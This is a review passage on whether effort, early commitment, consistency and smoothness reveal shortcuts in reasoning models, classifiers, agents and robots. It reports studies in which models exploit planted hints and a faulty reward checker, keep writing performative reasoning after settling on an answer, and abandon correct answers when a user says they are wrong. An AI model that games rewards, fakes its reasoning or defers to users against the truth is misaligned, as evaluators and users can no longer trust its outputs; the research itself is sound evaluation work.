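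Mallappa checked this explanation within single traces, where the problem and the outcome stay the same. As the examined part of a competition trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest average fell by 0.74. Shuffling the trace's tokens, which destroys the slow drift but keeps every value, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same mixture of slow and fast changes but random timing, the lowest average fell by 1.10, so the drift alone was enough to produce the whole effect.

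The explanation accounts for less of the result on the school problems. Three-quarters of the finished traces there were shorter than 2,048 tokens, and for these the DeepConf score is the average confidence of the whole trace. Average confidence was lower in longer traces on these problems, so taking the minimum cannot be the only reason that longer traces score lower.

Mallappa found a weak signal that trace length does not explain. Confidence fluctuated slightly more from token to token in wrong traces, but using this to select traces did not improve the majority vote. Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces contained more of these words per thousand tokens, which matches Hassid and colleagues' counts.

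The audit covers one small model, and DeepConf's developers report gains with much larger models on harder problems. Mallappa accepts that the score may add information there. Still, an evaluator should not treat a short trace and a high DeepConf score as two independent signs until someone has checked how much they overlap.

### Trace length across different questions

Across questions, trace length depends mainly on difficulty. Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. Nemotron Super wrote an average of 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 16,600 on the hardest. Within each third, correct solutions were shorter than incorrect ones. But a short trace was not a sign of success on the hardest third of the science questions, where three of the models wrote slightly more when they were right than when they were wrong, and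 the fourth wrote the same amount.

Reasoning traces may also stop getting longer with difficulty when problems become too hard. The best-known claim of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. The traces grew longer up to a point, then became shorter as accuracy collapsed, although the models had room to write more.

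Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that writing out every move for a large tower could exceed a model's output limit. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. These objections mainly concern the collapse in accuracy, but they also make the fall in effort harder to interpret. A model that stops because the full list of moves would be too long may still have detected that the puzzle is hard.

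Su and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on ordinary mathematics problems with short answers. They called a problem hard for a model if all ten of its attempts were wrong. On competition problems that were hard for both of their models, the first model wrote 5,846 tokens on average and the second 6,500. Both wrote more, 6,646 and 7,387 tokens, on problems that only the first could sometimes solve. The limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt probably cut off many attempts, which would blur these differences. The pattern also varied, since both models wrote the least on problems that only the second could sometimes solve.

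If a model's effort drops when a problem is beyond its ability, a short trace could mean that the question was either easy or too hard. An evaluator who knows the right answer can easily tell which, but doesn't need the trace's length as a signal.

A model can also write a short explanation when it takes a shortcut. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation and then decide whether a document supports a claim. They sorted the test examples into ten equal groups by the length of the explanation. Accuracy was highest for medium-length explanations and lower at both extremes. When its explanations were very short, the model too often said that the document supported the claim. These errors tended to occur when the claim reused the document's wording, which a model can use as a shortcut in this task.

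If length reflected only difficulty, the shortest explanations should have gone with the easiest examples and the highest accuracy. They did not, which suggests that some were short because the model had matched words instead of checking the claim. But this comparison is across different examples, and Rao and colleagues warn that length varies with difficulty and does not itself cause the errors.

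### Early commitment on questions with planted hints

Researchers can test more directly whether low effort reveals a shortcut by giving models a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways with three models of three to four billion parameters.

In the first setting, the prompt for a mathematics question began by saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was correct. The second setting hid the answer in the question's index number, so a question whose answer was 42 was numbered 42. The models could not exploit this at first but learned to during reinforcement learning on questions numbered this way. In the third setting, the questions were normal but the reward was faulty, because the program that checked answers during training accepted any multiple of 5 as well as the right answer. The researchers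 set up similar hints and faults for questions about computer code.

The study defines a shortcut counterfactually, by what would have happened under different conditions. In the two settings with hints, a solution counts as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint but incorrectly without it. In the setting with a faulty reward, a solution counts as a shortcut if the faulty checking program accepts the answer but a sound one rejects it. Removing a hint is a perturbation test, so this study comes close to the check that an informative signal has to pass. Some labels may be wrong, because a model's answers vary from run to run and it could fail without the hint by chance.

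To measure early commitment, Zhang and colleagues interrupted the trace after each step, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They scored each trace by the area under its confidence curve, which is roughly the average confidence over all steps. A model with 90% confidence at each of four steps would score 0.90, and one whose confidence rose from 30% to 40%, 60% and 90% would score 0.55, although both end at 90%.

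The table shows how well each of five confidence measures separated Qwen2.5-3B's shortcuts from its sound solutions to the mathematics questions. An AUROC above 0.5 means that confidence through the trace tended to be higher for shortcuts than for sound solutions.

| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Hidden number | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among eight forced answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
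| Concentration of the next-token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Probability of replying that the answer would pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Stated confidence | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |

Answer agreement worked in all three settings, with an AUROC of up to about 0.94, but it is slow because the model has to answer eight times after every step. The researchers' own method, in the second row, needs only one forced answer per step. It measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible first tokens of the answer, whatever those tokens are. The two methods did about equally well on mathematics. Both were weaker on code, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78, perhaps because the answers were longer and their first token was less informative.

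Measuring the probability of the right answer failed in the faulty-reward case because the shortcut led to wrong answers. A model that settles early on a convenient multiple of 5 gives the right answer a low probability throughout. An evaluator using this measure would have to know the right answer and that the shortcut leads to it.

The models' self-reports were mostly at chance or worse. An AUROC consistently well below 0.5 would still be useful, since an evaluator could read the signal in reverse. But stated confidence scored 0.763 with the professor's hint on mathematics and 0.330 with the same kind of hint on code, so an evaluator would not know which way to read it. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the models understate their confidence when they take shortcuts. In the settings with hints, however, the models' doubt may simply reflect the difficulty of the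 questions, because a shortcut there is by definition a solution to a question that the model gets wrong unaided. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study's high AUROCs also depend on its choice of questions. For mathematics, the researchers kept only hard questions that an older model with eight billion parameters could sometimes solve when given 64 attempts. A small model can work out few of these answers immediately, so if it settles on an answer at once, it probably got it from something other than its reasoning.

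### Questions that a competent model answers at once

A model may settle on an answer early on easier questions because it knows the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early commitment in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, without planting any shortcuts. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer from unfinished reasoning traces: forcing the model to answer early, probing its internal activity, and having a separate language model judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

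On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, while the reader of the text could not until much later. The models had often settled on an answer and then kept writing as if they were still working it out, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions that Hassid and colleagues also used, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

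The researchers measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved over the trace. A gap of 0 means that the text and the internal answer develop together. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.417 on the exam and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS had a gap of 0.435 on the exam and 0.227 on the harder science questions, so it still did some performative reasoning there.

When the researchers stopped each trace as soon as the probe was confident enough, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the exam and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. An evaluator who treated early commitment as a sign of a shortcut would have raised many false alarms on the exam. But this result doesn't prove that the early answers came from sound knowledge. A model that had memorised the exam would also settle on its answers early, and stopping it early would not reduce its score.

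In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could also generally read the final answer earlier in larger, more capable models. It reached high accuracy quickly on the full model, which has 671 billion parameters, but improved little until late in the trace on versions with 7 to 32 billion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter version on the same exam. A quarter of the way through the trace, its probe predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. This is weak evidence by itself, because one of the experiment's controls failed and its probe saw only 64 tokens at a time, but it fits the pattern that smaller models settle later. An evaluator comparing models on this exam might therefore be most likely to suspect the most capable one of taking a shortcut, because its answer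 can be read earliest.

Difficulty matters because it changes how strongly early commitment indicates a shortcut. Suppose that on easy questions, 90% of sound solutions and 90% of shortcuts involve early commitment. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so early commitment is not evidence either way. Suppose that on hard questions, 80% of shortcuts still involve early commitment but only 10% of sound solutions do. If sound solutions and shortcuts are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' theorem, observing early commitment lowers the probability that a solution is sound from 50% to 11%. These figures are hypothetical, but the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Boppana and colleagues are consistent with such a difference between easy and hard questions.

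An evaluator who wants to use early commitment therefore needs a separate estimate of how hard the question is for that model. The model's own timing cannot provide this, because a shortcut makes a hard question look easy. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the evaluator gets the estimate by removing the hint and asking again, but this requires knowing the shortcut, and anyone who can run that test needs early commitment less as a signal. Human judgement or the effort of comparable models might give a rough estimate, but a question that is hard for people may be easy for a large language model, and comparable models may share the shortcut.

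### Early answers in the layers of a network

The same problem came up in research on image classifiers before reasoning models existed. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) defined a picture's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which a network has effectively chosen its label. At each layer, they found the 30 training pictures that the network represented most similarly and took their most common label as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all predictions match the network's final answer. If the predictions at layers 1 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, and the final answer is cat, the depth is 3.

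Clear, typical pictures had low depths, and confusing or mislabelled ones had high depths. Predictions with low depth were also more likely to be right, which supports treating ease as a sign of soundness on familiar data. They were also more consistent. When Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of a network on different random selections of the data, the copies mostly agreed on pictures with low depth, though sometimes on the wrong label. Koriat similarly found that people's confidence predicted whether they would repeat an answer, even when it was wrong.

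Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They first showed that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the real task. They trained a network to tell coats from dresses, and above each clothing picture they placed a second picture that always matched the label in training. When the second picture was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify than clothing, the network got 99.95% right on similar pictures but only 50.75% with the digit blanked out. When it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify, the network relied on the clothing and still got 98.95% right without the photograph.

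A harmful shortcut should therefore lower the prediction depth. Murali and colleagues tested this with handwritten Japanese characters, adding a white patch whose position indicated the class. The average depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch classified about 8% of ordinary characters correctly, slightly worse than guessing among the ten classes, while the one trained without it classified about 98% correctly.

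A low depth alone would not have been suspicious. Ordinary handwritten digits had an average depth of 2.2 without any added cue, because they are easy to tell apart. The 1.06 stands out because the researchers knew the depth of the same characters without the patch, a comparison nobody has in advance for a real shortcut.

Murali and colleagues relied on medical knowledge instead when they studied their network for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain into the chest, and many X-rays of these patients therefore show a drain that was inserted after the diagnosis. The network settled many of its predictions in the early layers, which was surprising because even radiologists find the condition hard to detect. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced those layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUROC was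 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons.

The early peak appeared after a single pass through the training data, when accuracy showed no sign of a problem. This is some of the better evidence that low effort can serve as a warning, since it helped the researchers find a real shortcut. But someone had to judge that the task was too hard for such early answers, and then look at the heat maps to find the cause.

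Some shortcuts don't show up in the early layers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial cues to chest X-rays and attached a small classifier to each of several layers of the network to measure how confident a prediction could be at that layer. The cues were faint noise spread over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square that moved from image to image. In training, each cue always accompanied the disease.

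The network trained with noise was extremely overconfident from the earliest layers, compared with one trained on clean X-rays. The networks trained with squares became much more confident than the clean one only in later layers. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise is a simple feature that a network can detect with little processing, while a square takes more.

With the noise or the fixed square as the cue, the share of diseased patients that the network detected was 100 percentage points lower when the cue pointed to the wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one. With the moving square, it was 99 points lower. An evaluator who checked only the early layers could have caught the noise network and passed the other two, which were just as brittle.

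## Consistency across repeated runs and reworded tasks

An evaluator who can't see a system's reasoning trace or a network's layers can still give the system the same task again. An unchanged answer may still be wrong, even if it seems more trustworthy. On Koriat's account, people repeat a popular answer just as readily when it is mistaken.

An evaluator can test consistency by rerunning a task unchanged, rewording it without altering its meaning, or challenging the answer to see whether the system keeps it. A system may pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model can give the same answer ten times in a row and then drop it as soon as a user expresses doubt.

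### How widely repeated answers spread

Comparing repeated answers is easy when they are letters in a multiple-choice test. Free text is harder, because "St. Louis" and "They held it in St. Louis, Missouri" differ in wording but not in meaning. *Semantic entropy* is a measure of spread that ignores wording. It became widely known through *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), and it takes three steps:

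1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p_g × ln p_g, where p_g is the share of answers in group g.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times which city hosted the 1904 Olympic Games, and the model words each answer differently. Six answers mean St. Louis, three mean Paris and one means London. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten meant St. Louis, it would be 0. An evaluator who compared only the wording would count ten different answers in both cases and get an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

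Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as a date that changes from run to run. It cannot catch a mistake that a model has learned and repeats. It can also give a high value when nothing is wrong, because some requests, such as naming any French river, have many right answers.

A model can repeat its mistakes so often that the entropy of its answers is almost useless for detecting them. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) ran several small or older models 15 times on each question in a set of classification tasks. The answers are labels, so they don't need to be grouped by meaning. For Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the entropy of the answers had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.53 on four tasks. On one of these, which asks how two sentences from a scientific text are related, the researchers also used agreement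 among the runs as a confidence score. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.401, as happens when a model gives the same answer to a question on nearly every run and is wrong about 40% of the time.

### A score that constant failure can earn

The same problem affects consistency scores for agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and compute

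outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1. One that always fails scores (2 × 0 − 1)², which is also 1. One that succeeds half the time scores 0. The researchers used five runs per task, which allows these values:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
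| Score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and some tasks will split four to one or five to zero by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would therefore have an average consistency score of about 0.20 instead of 0.

The score can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. If one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while another solves each task in three runs out of five, both are right 60% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.04. The first agent's owner can find the 40 tasks it fails and give them to a person. The second agent might fail at any task, so its owner can't trust it with any of them, and a single success at a task is weak evidence that it will succeed at that task again.

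But the score measures how stable an agent's results are, not how good they are. An agent that solves each task 10% of the time would score 0.64 over many runs. If it improved to 60%, its score would fall to 0.04. The score also doesn't detect shortcuts. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so the bird classifier that relies only on the background scores 1, just like the one that relies on the bird.

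### Fifteen models, two benchmarks and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues applied this score and eleven others to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In the airline tasks, an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

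| Group | Measure | How the researchers computed it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when some tool calls fail, divided by ordinary accuracy |
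| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity, over the tasks on which it broke one |

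The researchers average the results for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but serious harm. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low throughout, so agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. The newest models were not reliably better. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order, and their resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. A weaker model may also score well on consistency because it fails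 every time, which the researchers suspect happened where consistency rose on GAIA's harder tasks. Settings may also have contributed, since the researchers turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, but reasoning models kept their defaults.

Robustness varied with the kind of change. To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The effect varied widely between models. Most of the leading ones lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. The researchers suggest that this is because τ-bench allows few valid sequences of action, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the instruction can lead an agent to run a different web search.

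Most models scored close to the maximum on faults and format changes. The high scores on faults may reflect a mild test. The testing program made 20% of tool calls fail, but in the published pseudocode the program itself then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would remain after these retries, so the agent would meet a failure in about 2% of its calls.

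The robustness ratios also compare totals, not results on individual tasks. An agent that solved 50 of 100 tasks in their original wording, and only the other 50 after rewording, would get a perfect ratio of 1. To find out whether an agent can still solve a particular task after rewording, an evaluator has to compare results task by task.

Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and these ratings were used to assess calibration and discrimination. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models and is generally best in Claude models. All the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination on GAIA has hardly improved and got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues report a general improvement on τ-bench, but their charts show that most models would have gained nothing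 by declining the tasks they rated with the least confidence. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have gained modestly. Such differences are hard to measure with 26 tasks.

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Removing 24 flawed tasks made agents look better calibrated but did not reliably raise their consistency or robustness scores.

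These results are evidence against treating consistency as a by-product of skill, at least in current agents. They do not show whether more consistent agents were also more robust at equal accuracy, which an evaluator looking for an easy warning sign would need to know. The study also used only one software set-up per benchmark, and another could give different results.

### Steady confidence in changing answers

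Rewording can change a model's confidence as well as its answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models (GPT-4o and a range of open models). The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The researchers reworded only the instruction, in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings for each question, averaged these standard deviations, and subtracted the result from 1.

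On the two question sets in the main results, SciQ and PopQA, the methods scored between 0.89 and 0.99, so confidence typically varied by 1 to 11 percentage points. Stated confidence was among the steadiest, varying by 1 or 2 points. These figures somewhat overstate the consistency, because the calculation leaves out any wording that led the model to an answer with a different meaning.

Steady confidence is reassuring only if the model would be less sure of a different answer. To check this, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They defined *sensitivity* as the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, minus the average difference within the largest, ignoring the sign. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital twice, with 80% and 82% confidence, and Sydney once, with 81%. The average difference is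 0.01 both between the groups and within the larger one, so the sensitivity is 0. If the model had given Sydney 40%, the sensitivity would be 0.41 − 0.01 = 0.40.

On the same two question sets, the ten methods scored between 0.00 and 0.25. Stated confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07, so models reported nearly the same confidence in answers with different meanings, though on most factual questions at most one of those answers can be right.

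A confidence score of this kind mainly reflects how hard the question is. One of the ten methods uses only the question to predict whether the model will be right. It scored 0.00 on sensitivity, yet its ECE was only 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA. In a simulation, an estimator given each question's difficulty but no information about the answer reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Agents can likewise get high pooled scores just by recognising difficult tasks. Steady confidence under rewording is therefore weak evidence that the model assessed its own answer.

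### Answers under challenge

Disputing a model's answer without adding new information about the problem tests whether the model keeps that answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many answers were right before and after each reply.

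| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with similar accuracy but reacted in opposite ways to being challenged. When asked whether it was sure, GPT-5.2 replaced 72 right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 6 mistakes. Claude hardly changed its answers when asked the same thing, but when told it was wrong, it gave up 93 of its 131 right answers. A model's reaction to one challenge didn't predict its reaction to the other. Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training on human ratings taught the models to defer to users.

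Giving up a right answer when challenged doesn't prove that the model reached it unsoundly. Claude may have had a good solution and also a habit of agreeing with people. Keeping an answer doesn't prove soundness either, since a model that rarely changes its answers would also keep its wrong ones. An evaluator could treat a kept answer as evidence only if models kept right answers more often than wrong ones when challenged. The published counts don't show whether they do, because they omit how often a model replaced one wrong answer with another.

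The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They added the rating to a model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 69.0, the highest of the four models, and the researchers interpreted this as good calibration. But a model that got 169 of the 200 questions right and claimed 100% confidence every time would also average 69.0, since (169 − 31) × 100 / 200 = 69. The score depends so much on accuracy that it can't show whether Gemini was less confident when it was wrong.

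### Adjusting confidence by distraction

Jawad and Caragea put the pressure into the question and use the model's reaction to correct its confidence. Their method, CaliDist, first records the model's answer and confidence p. It then asks again with a distractor added for each label the model did not choose. A distractor may assert a different answer ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), ask whether another answer could be right, or plant a misleading sentence in the text to be classified. Two quantities summarise the reaction:

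μ = (sum of the confidences in answers that changed) / (number of distractors)

δ = |p − average confidence under distraction|

CaliDist computes a raw reliability score, (1 − μ) / δ, adding a tiny constant to δ to avoid division by zero. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" with 90% confidence in a task with three labels, and therefore two distractors. If it keeps its answer both times, with 88% and 86% confidence, μ is 0, δ is 0.03 and the score is about 33. If it switches once, with 80% confidence, and keeps its answer once, with 70%, μ is 0.40, δ is 0.15 and the score is 4. CaliDist then rescales the scores and passes them through an S-shaped curve, fitted to 200 labelled examples, to set how far to reduce the original confidence, leaving the answer unchanged.

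If the model switched answers but was exactly 90% confident both times, δ would be 0 and the formula would give an enormous score despite the switch. The method could therefore miss a model that changes its answer without becoming less confident.

Even so, in the four models for which the researchers plotted accuracy against instability, answers that distraction hardly affected were often right more than 80% of the time, and accuracy fell steeply as instability grew. CaliDist lowered the average ECE from 0.23 to 0.07. Much of that gain could come from fitting a curve to labelled examples, because two standard corrections fitted to equally many examples did nearly as well for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. Their ECEs were 0.033 to 0.043, compared with 0.025 and 0.028 for CaliDist.

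The AUROC is better evidence that distraction adds information, since curve-fitting alone can't raise it. For Qwen3 8B on the four tasks where entropy over repeated answers was near chance, the model's own probabilities had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.70, and CaliDist raised them to between 0.64 and 0.78. CaliDist also used far fewer runs than the 15 each repeated-answer method needed. A task with three labels took three runs in all.

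The benefit was much smaller for stated confidence in the two commercial models. GPT-4o mini's average ECE was 0.119 before the adjustment and between 0.109 and 0.122 after it, depending on the distractor. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average ECE also changed little. The open models all had fewer than ten billion parameters, and Jawad and Caragea leave open whether much larger models would resist the distractors too well for the method to work.

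### Why a changed input tells an evaluator more

A rerun repeats the same input, including any shortcut cue it contains. Only the random draw and small irregularities in the computation vary. If the cue points strongly to one answer, the system will give that answer on every run. Rewording the task or adding distracting material changes the input, so these are small perturbation tests. Unlike most such tests, they can work without an answer key, because the evaluator can compare the system's outputs with one another.

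Rewording can expose an answer that depends on particular words. The models that recited the solutions to famous puzzles did better once researchers changed the setting and wording, so comparing answers across versions could have raised suspicion. Adding distracting text gives the model a rival cue, which is more likely to change an answer that has little support. The test still relies on someone's judgement that the change is irrelevant. For example, adding "This sentence contradicts the premise" to a sentence that a model must compare with a premise arguably changes the question.

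Each test can reveal only errors that depend on what it changes, so systematic errors can survive all of them. If the training data consistently taught a false belief, the model will express it however the question is worded, and may do so even after a suggestion that it is wrong. A model may also rely on a shortcut in the task's content. In the experiment with invented people, the surname that misled the models would stay in the question however the evaluator worded it. To expose that shortcut, the evaluator would have to change the surname and keep the person's history the same. The tests can also miss a model's misunderstanding of what the task requires if every version can be misread in the same way.

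Comparing answers from more systems doesn't necessarily help. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If three agents each failed 10% of the time independently, all three would fail together on about 1 task in 1,000. If their failures all had the same cause, they would fail together on about 100, and their agreement would be no better evidence than one agent's answer. Pan and colleagues also count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, which comparing final answers can't detect.

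## Smooth action in robots and route planners

A robot arm that reaches for a bowl in one even movement looks more skilled than one that jerks and hesitates. An evaluator can measure smoothness from a record of the arm's positions, without access to the network that controls it. But a robot can repeat a memorised movement smoothly, much as an image classifier can label a photo confidently because of its background.

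### How robots learn from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing each task. The expert may be a person steering the arm or a planning program. For each moment, the recording contains the camera images, the arm's position and the expert's next movement, and training adjusts the network to reproduce that movement. Many models predict a short series of movements, called an *action chunk*, at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model receives new images.

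This training rewards any movement that matches the expert's, whichever cue the network used to produce it. *Perturbot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes three shortcuts that can result. An object close to the camera on the robot's wrist can draw the arm away from the object it should pick up. A robot that has only ever picked up bowls may grasp a bowl when the instruction is to push it. A robot whose gripper has closed on nothing may lift anyway, because a lift always came next in the demonstrations. In this last case, carrying on smoothly is a mistake, and a robot that reacted to the empty gripper would look clumsier because it would have to stop, reopen the gripper and try again.

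Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, divided into four suites. A model usually attempts each task 50 times, and a program checks whether each attempt reaches the goal. The success rate doesn't measure how the arm reached the goal. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in slightly different positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences as too small to see.

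### Measuring jerk

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel when a bus brakes suddenly. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, calculate the mean jerk of a robot's gripper from its recorded positions, x₁ to x_T:

mean jerk = 1/(T − 3) × Σ ‖x_{t+3} − 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} − x_t‖ / (Δt)³, for every t from 1 to T − 3

Δt is the time between two recordings, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector in three dimensions. With ten recordings per second, Δt is 0.1 seconds and (Δt)³ is 0.001. If the gripper moves in a straight line at constant speed through 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm, the expression between the bars is 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0, so the jerk is zero. If the gripper instead stops at 2 cm, the positions are 0, 1, 2 and 2 cm, and the expression is 2 − 6 + 3 − 0 = −1 cm. The jerk is then 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 metres per second cubed.

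Dividing by such a small number also magnifies measurement errors. A one-millimetre error in a single position can produce an apparent jerk of 3 metres per second cubed in an arm that is moving perfectly evenly. Positions in a simulator are exact, but on a real robot, sensor noise could look like unsteady movement.

### High scores from memorised movements

Zhou and colleagues tested three widely used models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) on versions of the LIBERO tasks in which they changed the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instructions, the surroundings, or the task itself. The models succeeded in more than 90% of standard attempts but failed almost completely when the objects were moved or the task was changed. In one suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts after the objects were moved, while the other two models never did.

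Individual attempts suggest that the models had memorised movements. In one, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket, but the researchers had replaced the dressing with alphabet soup. The model picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm reached for the usual spot and grasped air. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. An arm that repeats a memorised movement can be just as smooth when there is nothing to pick up. Zhou and colleagues chose these attempts as illustrations, so the attempts do not show how often such mistakes happen.

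*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change: the layout of the objects, the camera angle, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and noise in the images. The results varied greatly with the kind of change. For example, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of standard attempts, 78.5% with a different background, 15.8% with a different camera angle and 6.6% with a different starting pose.

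Moving the target object hurt performance much more than adding other objects to the scene. Clutter barely affected several models, which suggests that they had learned to focus on the right place, though perhaps not on the right object. When the researchers replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the models evidently needed to see the scene. But they may have used the images mainly to select a familiar movement.

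### How far later models have improved

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, even without training on altered tasks. The table combines results from Fei and colleagues with results from two 2026 papers. *RoboSeed* evaluates the model ABot-M0, and *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, introduces the model PatchWAM.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
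| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% |
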